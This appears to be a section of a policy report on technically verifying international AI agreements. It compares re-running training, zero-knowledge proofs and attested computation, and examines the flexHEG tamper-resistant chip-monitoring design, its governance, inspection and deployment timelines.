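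Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of picking a bad step by concentrating on steps with unusual readings. For the same odds, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where somebody had altered the learning rate. When the provider had skipped updates, the method took 38% longer than random checking, because most of the skipped steps did not have unusual readings.

Checking inference is easier. In *DiFR*, the provider and the verifier use the same random seed to choose tokens, so the verifier knows almost exactly which answer an honest provider would give. The verifier runs the answer through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is several times faster than generating it. More than 98% of an honest provider's tokens match. If the provider secretly compresses the model to 4-bit numbers to save money, the verifier can detect it almost every time from 300 tokens. The method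 costs the provider nothing, and anyone can already use it to check companies that serve open-weight models.

The drawback of all these methods is that whoever repeats the work needs the weights and, for training, the data as well. These are a developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit proposes using a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would load the weights and data there, and only the verdict would leave the cluster.

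### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that fixes them without disclosing them. The developer then translates the computation into equations over whole numbers and produces a proof that they all hold. The verifier can check this proof in seconds or less, without repeating the computation. The guarantee is mathematical, so it holds regardless of who owns the chips or what they have done to them.

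Producing the proof is the slow step. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a well-known system from 2024, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. On ordinary CPUs, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, with only 16 tokens of text. The lowest recent times for bigger models are in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), at 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, with 512 tokens. The researchers timed the main operations separately, so a complete proof would presumably take longer.

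These times are acceptable for an occasional audit of a mid-sized model but far too long for a service that answers millions of prompts. Training is even harder to prove. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and the team calls the approach impractical for large language models.

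A developer can instead prove something about the finished model. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text or how often it refuses dangerous requests. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test questions, so the developer can't train on them. The developer then returns the score with a proof that the committed model earned it. The work needed to produce the proof doesn't depend on how long training took, but the proof contains no information about how much computation or what data went into the model. It could support a rule that models must pass a safety test, but not a limit on training.

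The proof covers a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, so the verifier has to accept that the copy behaves like the original. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) also found, in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, that a valid proof of inference can still reveal little about the model behind it.

*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a compromise that requires less computation. The provider commits to every intermediate value of the computation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then discloses only some of those values for checking. This gives the verifier weaker evidence and reveals a few of the weights.

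### Attested computation

If the verifier trusts a chip, nobody has to repeat the work or prove it mathematically. An ordinary attestation report covers the software that a machine loaded. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, January 2026) extends this to the work that the software did. Its program runs in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel CPU, with an H100 in confidential mode. The program hashes all of a task's inputs and outputs, and the CPU signs these hashes together with a hash of the program. The evidence also includes the GPU's own attestation report.

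The signed statement can cover most stages in the life of a model:

- how somebody prepared a dataset, and what the dataset contains on average
- which data, settings and architecture produced a trained model
- which original model somebody fine-tuned or compressed
- what a model scored in a test
- which model gave a certain answer, or held a whole conversation

Statements can also form a chain. One might show that a dataset went through a certain filter, another that a developer fine-tuned a model on the filtered data, and a third that this model produced a given answer. The verifier receives only hashes, so the data and weights stay secret.

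Large datasets made this difficult. They don't fit in protected memory, so the program reads them from a disk that the operator controls, and training software reads the records in random order. An ordinary hash would change with the order. The team therefore hashes each record dᵢ together with its position i and multiplies the results:

h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q,

where q is a large prime number. The product is the same in any order, but it changes if the operator alters, swaps or repeats a record.

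Chantasantitam and colleagues give the overhead as less than 11% for common operations, which they mostly calculate as a share of the total time. The table instead shows how much longer each task took than in the same confidential virtual machine without the extra hashing and signing.

| Task | Data in protected memory | Data on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.01% | 6% |
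| Fine-tuning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.1–0.2% | 1–2% |
| Testing those models on MMLU | 1–3% | 8–13% |
| Preparing a dataset | 0.4% | 60% |
| Conversation with 50 prompts | 4–13% | Not tested |
| One prompt | 84–198% | Not tested |

Attestation has a high overhead for a single prompt because the program has to hash the whole model first, which takes longer than generating the answer. For longer workloads, it has far less overhead than the other methods of checking training.

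The protocol's weakness is physical access. The team excludes attackers who tap the memory bus or swap the GPU, and it treats side channels as a separate problem. The TEE.fail attack extracted the keys Intel CPUs use to sign such statements, and an operator with such a key can sign any claim about any model. The team checked its protocol with software that searches for logical flaws and found none, but that analysis assumes the keys stay secret. If the operator is the suspect, the evidence is no more reliable than the seals and cameras around the server.

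The prototype also used a single GPU, whereas every frontier model needs distributed training. Chantasantitam and colleagues think each machine in a cluster could report on its own share of the data, but they leave proofs of distributed training to future work.

### Comparing the three routes

| | Re-running samples | Zero-knowledge proof | Attested computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Does this training record really lead to these weights? | What does this secret model score on my test? | Did this program turn these inputs into this output? |
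| Cost | For training, from 14% extra to five times the usual cost | Minutes per run of a mid-sized model, impractical for training | Up to about 13% extra for most long tasks |
| Privacy | Verifier needs the weights and data, or a cluster that both sides trust | Weights and training data stay secret | Verifier receives hashes |
| Reliance on hardware | None for the re-run, but Shavit's logs need trusted firmware | None | CPU, GPU and their makers' keys |

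For an agreement that limits training, re-running looks like the best of the three, since it checks the training itself and still works if the operator has broken into its own chips. Attestation could reduce the number of re-runs. A developer might attest to all its work, and the verifier would repeat a small random part of it to check those statements. Zero-knowledge proofs suit a narrower purpose, such as showing a foreign regulator that a secret model passed a test.

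### Work that nobody declared

A developer could pass every one of these checks and still break the rules. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s and proves, truthfully, what 90% of them did for 90 days. At their peak rate, the other 10,000 could perform

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ per second × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is almost eight times the suggested ceiling of 10²⁵ for a training run. The proofs are all valid, but they concern only the work that the developer chose to present.

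To show that nothing else ran, the developer has to account for all its computing capacity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this as proving every workload and then showing that the operations add up to what the data centres could have done. The two totals rarely match. In a comparison by Donaghy and colleagues, well-optimised ordinary training used at most 41% of the GPUs' peak rate, so an honest count would leave more than half of the nominal capacity unexplained. Counting hours of chip time avoids this problem, but the verifier then has to confirm that the declared work needed those hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an operator could claim more repetition than took place and use the difference for hidden work.

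Spare capacity also makes the declared work harder to check. Baker and colleagues note that re-running is more convincing if the operator has no computing power left over to forge a record. Kimpson and colleagues' power-based bound in turn relies on re-running and similar methods to confirm the declared work behind it.

Shavit's logs are an exception, because the firmware takes snapshots whether or not the operator has declared anything. A hash that matches no training record is evidence against the operator. This is the main advantage of putting the logs in the chip, but it is lost if the operator can switch off the firmware or keep some chips out of the scheme.

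*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that a verifier hash and timestamp all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. Nobody would have to trust the chips. But a hidden job that uses data already inside might produce little traffic until someone exports the result, and the method would not cover chips in a data centre the verifier doesn't know about.

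## A sealed chip with its own monitoring processor

Shavit's logs and most of the other mechanisms share a weakness, which is that the party under suspicion controls the machine. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) proposal would take away some of that control. Each AI chip would get a second processor, called the guarantee processor, and a sealed enclosure around both would react to attempts to open it. The guarantee processor would check compliance with rules the parties had agreed on, and software updates would add new rules. The adversary is the chip's owner, and the designers are most interested in the case where the owner is a state.

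### From a memo to a three-part report

The idea came from David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher. A short memo from August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set two conditions. Even highly sophisticated physical tampering must not get around the check without leaving the chip permanently useless, and decision-makers must be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The design had four layers:

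- a secure processor that decides whether a computation follows the rules
- inputs for that processor, such as the chip's instructions, performance counters and a protected clock
- sensors that detect tampering, with a mechanism that disables the chip
- a power source that keeps all this running when the chip is unplugged

One option the memo gave for the last two layers was nanothermite, a material that releases intense heat when lit. A circuit would need power to prevent ignition, so cutting the power would destroy the chip, and even a chip in transit would need a power supply. The memo gave the components readiness levels between 2 and 6, set a goal of raising them all to at least 7, and predicted "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. It suggested that such chips would make central registries, location checks and human inspections unnecessary.

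*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) followed in September with a first potential design. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, then commissioned a three-part report, which came out in April 2025. Its overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, was less ambitious, widening the definition and accepting that early versions may have to compromise on security. In the third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) brought back the registry and the random inspections, because they don't expect the enclosure to be perfectly tamper-proof, at least at first. This concession matters because the device then has to compete with simpler methods that also need inspectors.

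### Where the guarantee processor sits

The guarantee processor has to monitor the AI chip without slowing it down much. It would read data and instructions as they enter and leave the chip, check them locally, and sign a short statement, for instance that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train. The developer could show this statement to a verifier without revealing the exact figure or any code.

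*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second part of the report, recommends making the guarantee processor an interlock, meaning that everything entering or leaving the AI chip has to pass through the processor or a buffer the processor can read. The AI chip can then remain a black box. A passive sensor is easier to build, but an attacker can more easily feed it false readings.

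One place for the interlock is right beside the AI chip or inside its package, where it would have the fullest view. But it would also have to keep up with the fastest traffic and encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure. The designers estimate that encryption takes about 75 simple operations per byte. For an H100, which can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, encrypting all NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of

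900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%

of the chip's computing power. The figure is about 11% for traffic to the chip's memory and 0.5% for the slower PCIe connection. Dedicated circuits would probably do better, but only the chip's manufacturer could add them there.

The other place is the network card, which connects each server to the rest of the data centre. Outsiders could build this version, since data centres can already swap in cards from different suppliers, and Amazon uses its own cards as a security boundary between customers. A modern card handles up to 100 GB/s, has encryption circuits and can run programs.

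A network-card interlock would be reliable mainly for traffic between racks. In Nvidia's current racks, 72 GPUs exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network card. A card can also read a GPU's memory directly, but a sophisticated operator might manipulate the components those reads travel through, and Nvidia's confidential mode has so far blocked them. Monitoring traffic between racks may be enough to catch a frontier training run, which needs hundreds of racks, but not to enforce rules about small jobs.

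The guarantee processor can be modest. The designers would like it to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell GPU, about 0.5% of the chip, to spot-check results. They aim to keep the whole system's overhead to 1% or 2% in ordinary use and consider 5% acceptable if regulation requires it.

### The enclosure and its response

Banks and governments have used sealed security modules for decades. A typical enclosure has a fine conductive mesh in its walls, and drilling through the mesh changes its electrical resistance or capacitance. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

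If the enclosure responds to tampering by wiping the chip's secret keys, the chip can no longer sign statements, which alerts the verifier. But the owner still has a working AI chip and could move it to a secret data centre. To prevent that, the enclosure has to destroy the chip. Besides nanothermite, the designers suggest capacitors that discharge into the circuits, or thousands of antifuses spread across the chip. The capacitors look easiest to add to existing chips, whereas antifuses have to be part of the original design.

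The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor and have no connection that could trigger it remotely. Somebody who stole the keys for rule updates could therefore stop chips from working, but could not destroy them. A false alarm could still destroy a chip. If one chip in a thousand had a false alarm each year, an owner of 100,000 H100s, at $30,000 each, would lose 100 chips worth $3 million a year. The designers require false alarms to be rare but give no target rate.

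AI chips are harder to seal than a bank's security module because they give off so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for a B200. The enclosure wall could be a very thin layer between the chip and its cooling plate, or coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat out through the wall. For air cooling, the designers suggest a metallic foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool.

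Repairs are also a problem, because for security nobody should open the enclosure again. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, Meta had 466 interruptions, and it traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. That makes at most 363 hardware failures. At the same rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have up to

363 × (72 / 16,000) × (365 / 54) ≈ 11 failures per year.

Many of these failures would need only a restart, but some GPUs would fail permanently, so the maker could include spares. Sealing each chip separately avoids the problem, but the enclosure would have to fit into a much tighter space. Each chip design would also need a new enclosure.

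As of April 2025, four devices on the market had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such modules. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. The designers still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they can't say how much the attack would cost per device. O'Gara and colleagues also list protection against state-level attackers as an open challenge. By these estimates, no existing enclosure meets the memo's condition that tampering must always fail.

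### Counting operations across many chips

The report's most detailed example is a limit on the number of operations that go into one model. A single chip's counter is not enough, because thousands of chips contribute and constantly exchange results. Adding up their counts gives the wrong total as soon as data loops back to a chip it came from.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its results to chip B. B performs another 1,000 and sends the new results back. If each chip keeps a single running total, B reports 3,000, and A adds this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000, because it has counted its own work twice.

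The solution is for each interlock to keep a log with a separate entry for every chip that may have contributed.

1. The operator turns each chip off and on again, which erases any results left over from earlier work.
2. The interlock gives itself a new session number and sets its own entry to zero.
3. As the chip works, the interlock raises that entry.
4. Whenever the chip sends data, the interlock sends its whole log ahead of the data.
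5. The receiving interlock compares the logs. For each chip i, it keeps the larger of the two entries, Lᵢ = max(Lᵢ, Lᵢ′).
6. The total behind any result is the sum of the entries, ΣLᵢ.

| Event | Log at A | Log at B | A's figure with a single running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty | 2,000 |
| A sends its results to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 2,000 |
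| B sends its results to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 5,000 |

Taking the larger entry works because a chip's own count only goes up, so a higher number already includes the lower one. If A performs 500 more operations and sends the results to B, B raises its entry for A to 2,500, for a correct total of 3,500.

A chip could do unlogged computation while it sends a long message, because the log has already gone out. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for such work to the log in advance and cuts off the message if the chip exceeds it. These allowances don't accumulate, because the receiver keeps the larger entry instead of adding the entries together.

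With a million chips, the log takes about 30 MB, which a fast network card sends in 0.3 milliseconds. That adds little to a transfer of gigabytes of gradients, but it would be a significant overhead for short messages unless some machines summarised the entries for whole groups. A record of every operation would be far larger. At 10 KB per second per chip, 100,000 chips would produce 1 GB per second, which is too much for every guarantee processor to keep its own copy.

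The method has a loophole at the edge of the cluster. An operator could train a model up to the limit, export it, and bring it back disguised as ordinary data with a count of zero. The designers offer two remedies. An auditor could inspect incoming data and confirm its origin, or the interlock could refuse large amounts of data until a certain time had passed since somebody registered its hash. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a delay of three months, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (The designers count ten waits and get 30.)

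They also suggest that a delay of a few seconds may be enough to stop an operator from combining several clusters at once. That now looks too optimistic, because participants in Covenant-72B exchanged updates only once every 20 minutes, so a few extra seconds would have made almost no difference. The interlock would instead have to rely on its record of unexplained data, which should show repeated transfers of two gigabytes.

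Each interlock also needs a reliable count for its own chip. It could read the chip's performance counters or its instructions, but then it depends on the chip to report them accurately. Measuring power draw avoids that dependence but gives only a rough figure. The designers prefer to have the developer's software declare each operation as it happens, while the guarantee processor repeats a random part of the work and compares the results. They consider this the most valuable research in the project and say it needs years of work.

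### Who can change the rules

As with licences, a flexHEG device could require several parties to sign each update. For a treaty, Aarne and Petrie suggest that every member of a small group of major states or blocs should have to sign any new rule. The rules could then be only as strict as the member least worried about AI would accept.

Every update would expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip without a valid update would lock itself. Otherwise an owner could avoid a stricter rule by never installing the update that contained it. But expiry also gives each state the same veto that makes shared licences contentious. A state that had secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips could use its veto to shut down its rivals' chips.

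Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of states, such as a majority, extend the rules already in force. This could be abused in a different way. If all the states sign a stricter rule but one of them can still extend the old rule on its own, that state could do so secretly and keep some of its data centres on the old version. Those chips can't detect that a newer rule exists. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder but makes a shutdown easier again. Chips could also report which version they are running, but an owner could avoid this by claiming that the chips were lost in transit. A third idea is to keep each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, but nobody has worked out the details.

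A fallback might limit the consequences of an expired update. The chip could return to a permanent set of basic rules that always allowed small clusters or approved models. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights but consider it technically very difficult. If the basic rules had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owners' help.

### Trusting a chip that a rival made

Today an American company designs most of the leading AI chips. Under a treaty between the United States and China, China would therefore have to accept a monitoring device inside an American product, or the United States would have to accept a Chinese device as evidence about China. The chip's owner fears espionage and sabotage, while the other side fears a hidden way to switch off the monitoring. In the February talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) made the owner's trust part of the specification, which allows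 no covert channel for surveillance.

Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to relying on the security features inside AI chips. The flexHEG designers have at least a partial reply to each.

| Obstacle | Evidence or example from Baker and colleagues | Reply from the flexHEG designers |
|---|---|---|
| Poor track record | Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies | A small, simple processor with a public design |
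| Weak security practices | Makers rarely ask leading outside experts to attack their chips | Public tests, with rewards for finding flaws |
| Speed comes before security | Fixing flaws can slow a chip or delay its release | A separate processor that can put security first |
| Untrusted suppliers | A rival state may influence the designer or the factory | Joint design, supervised production and random inspection |
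| The operator controls the building | Physical attacks on the chip | The enclosure, with cameras and inspections |
| Flaws that no update can fix | Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion | Updatable rules, and devices that fit existing chips |

The reply about speed is weaker for an interlock, because a processor that all traffic has to pass through can't be slow. Opening the design also helps more with the processor than with the enclosure, because mathematicians can sometimes prove that a circuit or program does exactly what its specification requires. No comparable method exists for a wall full of sensors, and a state that helped design one could leave it open to a particular kind of laser attack. Aarne and Petrie recall the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards. They propose that the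 partners justify every design choice to one another, so that an odd one stands out.

Makers of sealed modules usually keep their designs secret to make attacks harder, but the makers of a treaty device can't. Aarne and Petrie argue that this matters little, since the most likely attackers are the member states, which would know the design anyway.

If two blocs could not agree on a common design, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would accept a result only when both processors agreed. Each bloc could also add its own enclosure, one inside the other. Neither bloc would gain anything by hiding a flaw in its own half. Aarne and Petrie guess that this might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%. This design would protect against a secret loophole better than against sabotage, because either processor could block the chip by disagreeing.

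### Inspecting finished chips

A good design doesn't help if the factory builds something else. Aarne and Petrie would put cameras and observers in the factories, assign finished devices to customers at random, and take apart about one device in a thousand. If n devices in a batch are faulty, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Faulty devices | Chance that the sample contains one |
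|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Sampling therefore works well against a secret training run, which needs thousands of chips, but it is nearly useless against the theft of a model's weights, which may need only one faulty device.

The inspectors also have to recognise the fault in a chip they are examining. Chip companies already know how to do this in principle, by removing a chip's layers one at a time and photographing each under an electron microscope. But a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres wide, and the process destroys the chip. Inspectors could save time by examining a different layer on each of several identical chips. They would then have to show that the photographed circuits match the published design, which Baker and colleagues still consider an unsolved problem.

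A small guarantee processor is much easier to examine than a whole GPU, which is a good reason to keep them separate. Another option is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a regular grid of circuits that its user configures after manufacture. Irregularities are easier to spot in a regular grid, and a factory can't easily sabotage a function it doesn't know.

The verifier still needs to know something about the AI chip. If the chip's maker understated its speed, for instance, an operator could do more work than the verifier thought possible. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the maker's figures by comparing new chips with known ones.

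### How long replacement would take

Even a perfect design would be effective only once enough chips had it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that adding the hardware to all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on how fast Nvidia's total computing power has been growing. The full transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start in earnest. If they started now, it would end between 2030 and 2034.

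If computing power grew more slowly, old chips would stay competitive for longer. They would also remain good enough for smaller models, so Aarne and Petrie want a census of existing chips, with a registry and inspections for any that are not refitted.

This is why the designers emphasized retrofitting so heavily. A replacement network card, or an enclosure around a whole server, could reach existing machines without a new chip. They thought deployment could take two to four years if integration turned out to be easy. Retrofitting is less secure, though, because an attacker can separate an added part from the chip more easily than a circuit on the same piece of silicon. Large operators have also built their own network cards and management systems and would not give them up willingly.

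Manufacturers would need a reason to cooperate. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, argue that verification could make it feasible to export chips and AI capabilities broadly while controlling how buyers use them. That would appeal to a company that has lost a market to export controls. It is much less certain that a Chinese buyer would accept such a chip, given China's reaction to the H20.

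### Devices outside the chip

Baker and colleagues describe six independent layers of verification because they would rather not depend on any single device. One layer uses features inside the AI chip, two use devices outside it, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. They place recent versions of flexHEG among the outside devices, as a form of network tap.

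A network tap records a random sample of the data that passes between chips, and the verifier compares it with what the declared work should have produced. The other outside layer combines power meters with repeating part of the declared work. Both sides can vet such devices before installing them, and the verifier doesn't have to trust the AI chip's maker.

To record all the traffic between AI chips, a tap would have to sit inside proprietary networking hardware, some of it in the same package as the chip. A tap farther away misses part of the traffic and can't read encrypted data. Blackwell's encrypted NVLink, which protects a developer from thieves, would therefore also keep the verifier from reading the traffic unless the developer shared the keys. One device per chip would have required 1.5 to 2 million devices for the H100s that Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024. One per rack would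 be cheaper but less precise.

Human sources are available much sooner. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini names 1,254, and any of them might disclose what they know. Baker and colleagues warn that human sources may become less useful as AI takes over more of the work.

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart reach a similar view in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Bandwidth limits also need people on site, while location checks need chips that protect their keys better. They think one version of flexHEG could be ready for retrofitting after less than two years of design and testing, which makes it one of the more promising options. Most of the others need years of research.

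They mainly argue that inspectors' physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. It isn't an equal substitute, though, because the chips that need the strongest enclosure are those in states that refuse inspectors.

### Seals instead of self-destruction

The designers' most practical reply to doubts about tamper-proofing is that many agreements don't need it. They distinguish a covert opponent, who breaks the rules only if nobody will notice, from an overt one, who is willing to break them openly. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough against a covert opponent if inspectors check a random sample. It probably needs no battery or explosive. Data centres already have cameras, and nuclear inspectors have long experience with seals. Some older seals could be broken without detection, but doing this to a large share of a data centre's chips would be much harder.

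An overt opponent doesn't care about a broken seal. Stopping one requires a chip that enforces the rules and destroys itself before anybody can remove them. That sounds safer, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that it makes an agreement more stable. They use a simple model with two states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning an unrestricted AI race is worth w, and losing it is worth 0, as is a catastrophe, which happens with probability p. If the state that breaks the agreement first wins with probability q, breaking it pays only when

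w × (1 − p) × q > 1.

With w = 1.5 and p = 0.1, q has to exceed 0.74. If chips only report what they do, the other side soon notices a violation and can respond with all its own chips, so q stays near one half. If chips enforce the rules, a state that finds a flaw in the enforcement mechanism can remove the limits on its own chips while its rival's chips stay restricted, and q may be much higher.

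The result depends heavily on the assumption that defeat is as bad as catastrophe. If a state valued defeat at 0.3, breaking the agreement would be the better choice once q reached 0.68. Reporting also leaves every state with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a race could begin at once if the agreement collapsed. Still, the argument supports starting with seals and reports, which are also the parts engineers could build soonest.

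### What exists in late 2026

The roadmap in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* has a budget of $10 million to $100 million and four projects.

| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor, including a study of existing network cards | 12–44 person-years |
| Logging and checking what the chips compute | About 24 person-years |
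| Automatic checks of the rules | 4 person-years for basic rules, at least 10 for advanced ones |

That is a small effort by the chip industry's standards, but the known funding is smaller still. Baker and colleagues report that the Survival and Flourishing Fund granted $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy announced expected funding of $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms in general.

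The April 2025 report mentions one existing flexHEG prototype, which takes high-resolution power measurements but has no control over the chip's data. Since then, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated an AI chip sealed in an enclosure with a working guarantee processor, although the memo expressed hope for prototypes by the end of 2025. Some of the parts exist, including open-source security processors such as OpenTitan, programmable network cards and the sealed modules that IBM sells.

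Standards are at an early stage too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* planned to release its first hardware governance design profile in late 2026, as a foundation for further research and development. A shared profile could help separate teams build parts that fit together, but the teams would still have to build those parts and test them against attacks. The designers wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies are building this decade. They estimated that an easy integration would take two to four years, so a project that began now would finish between late 2028 and late 2030.
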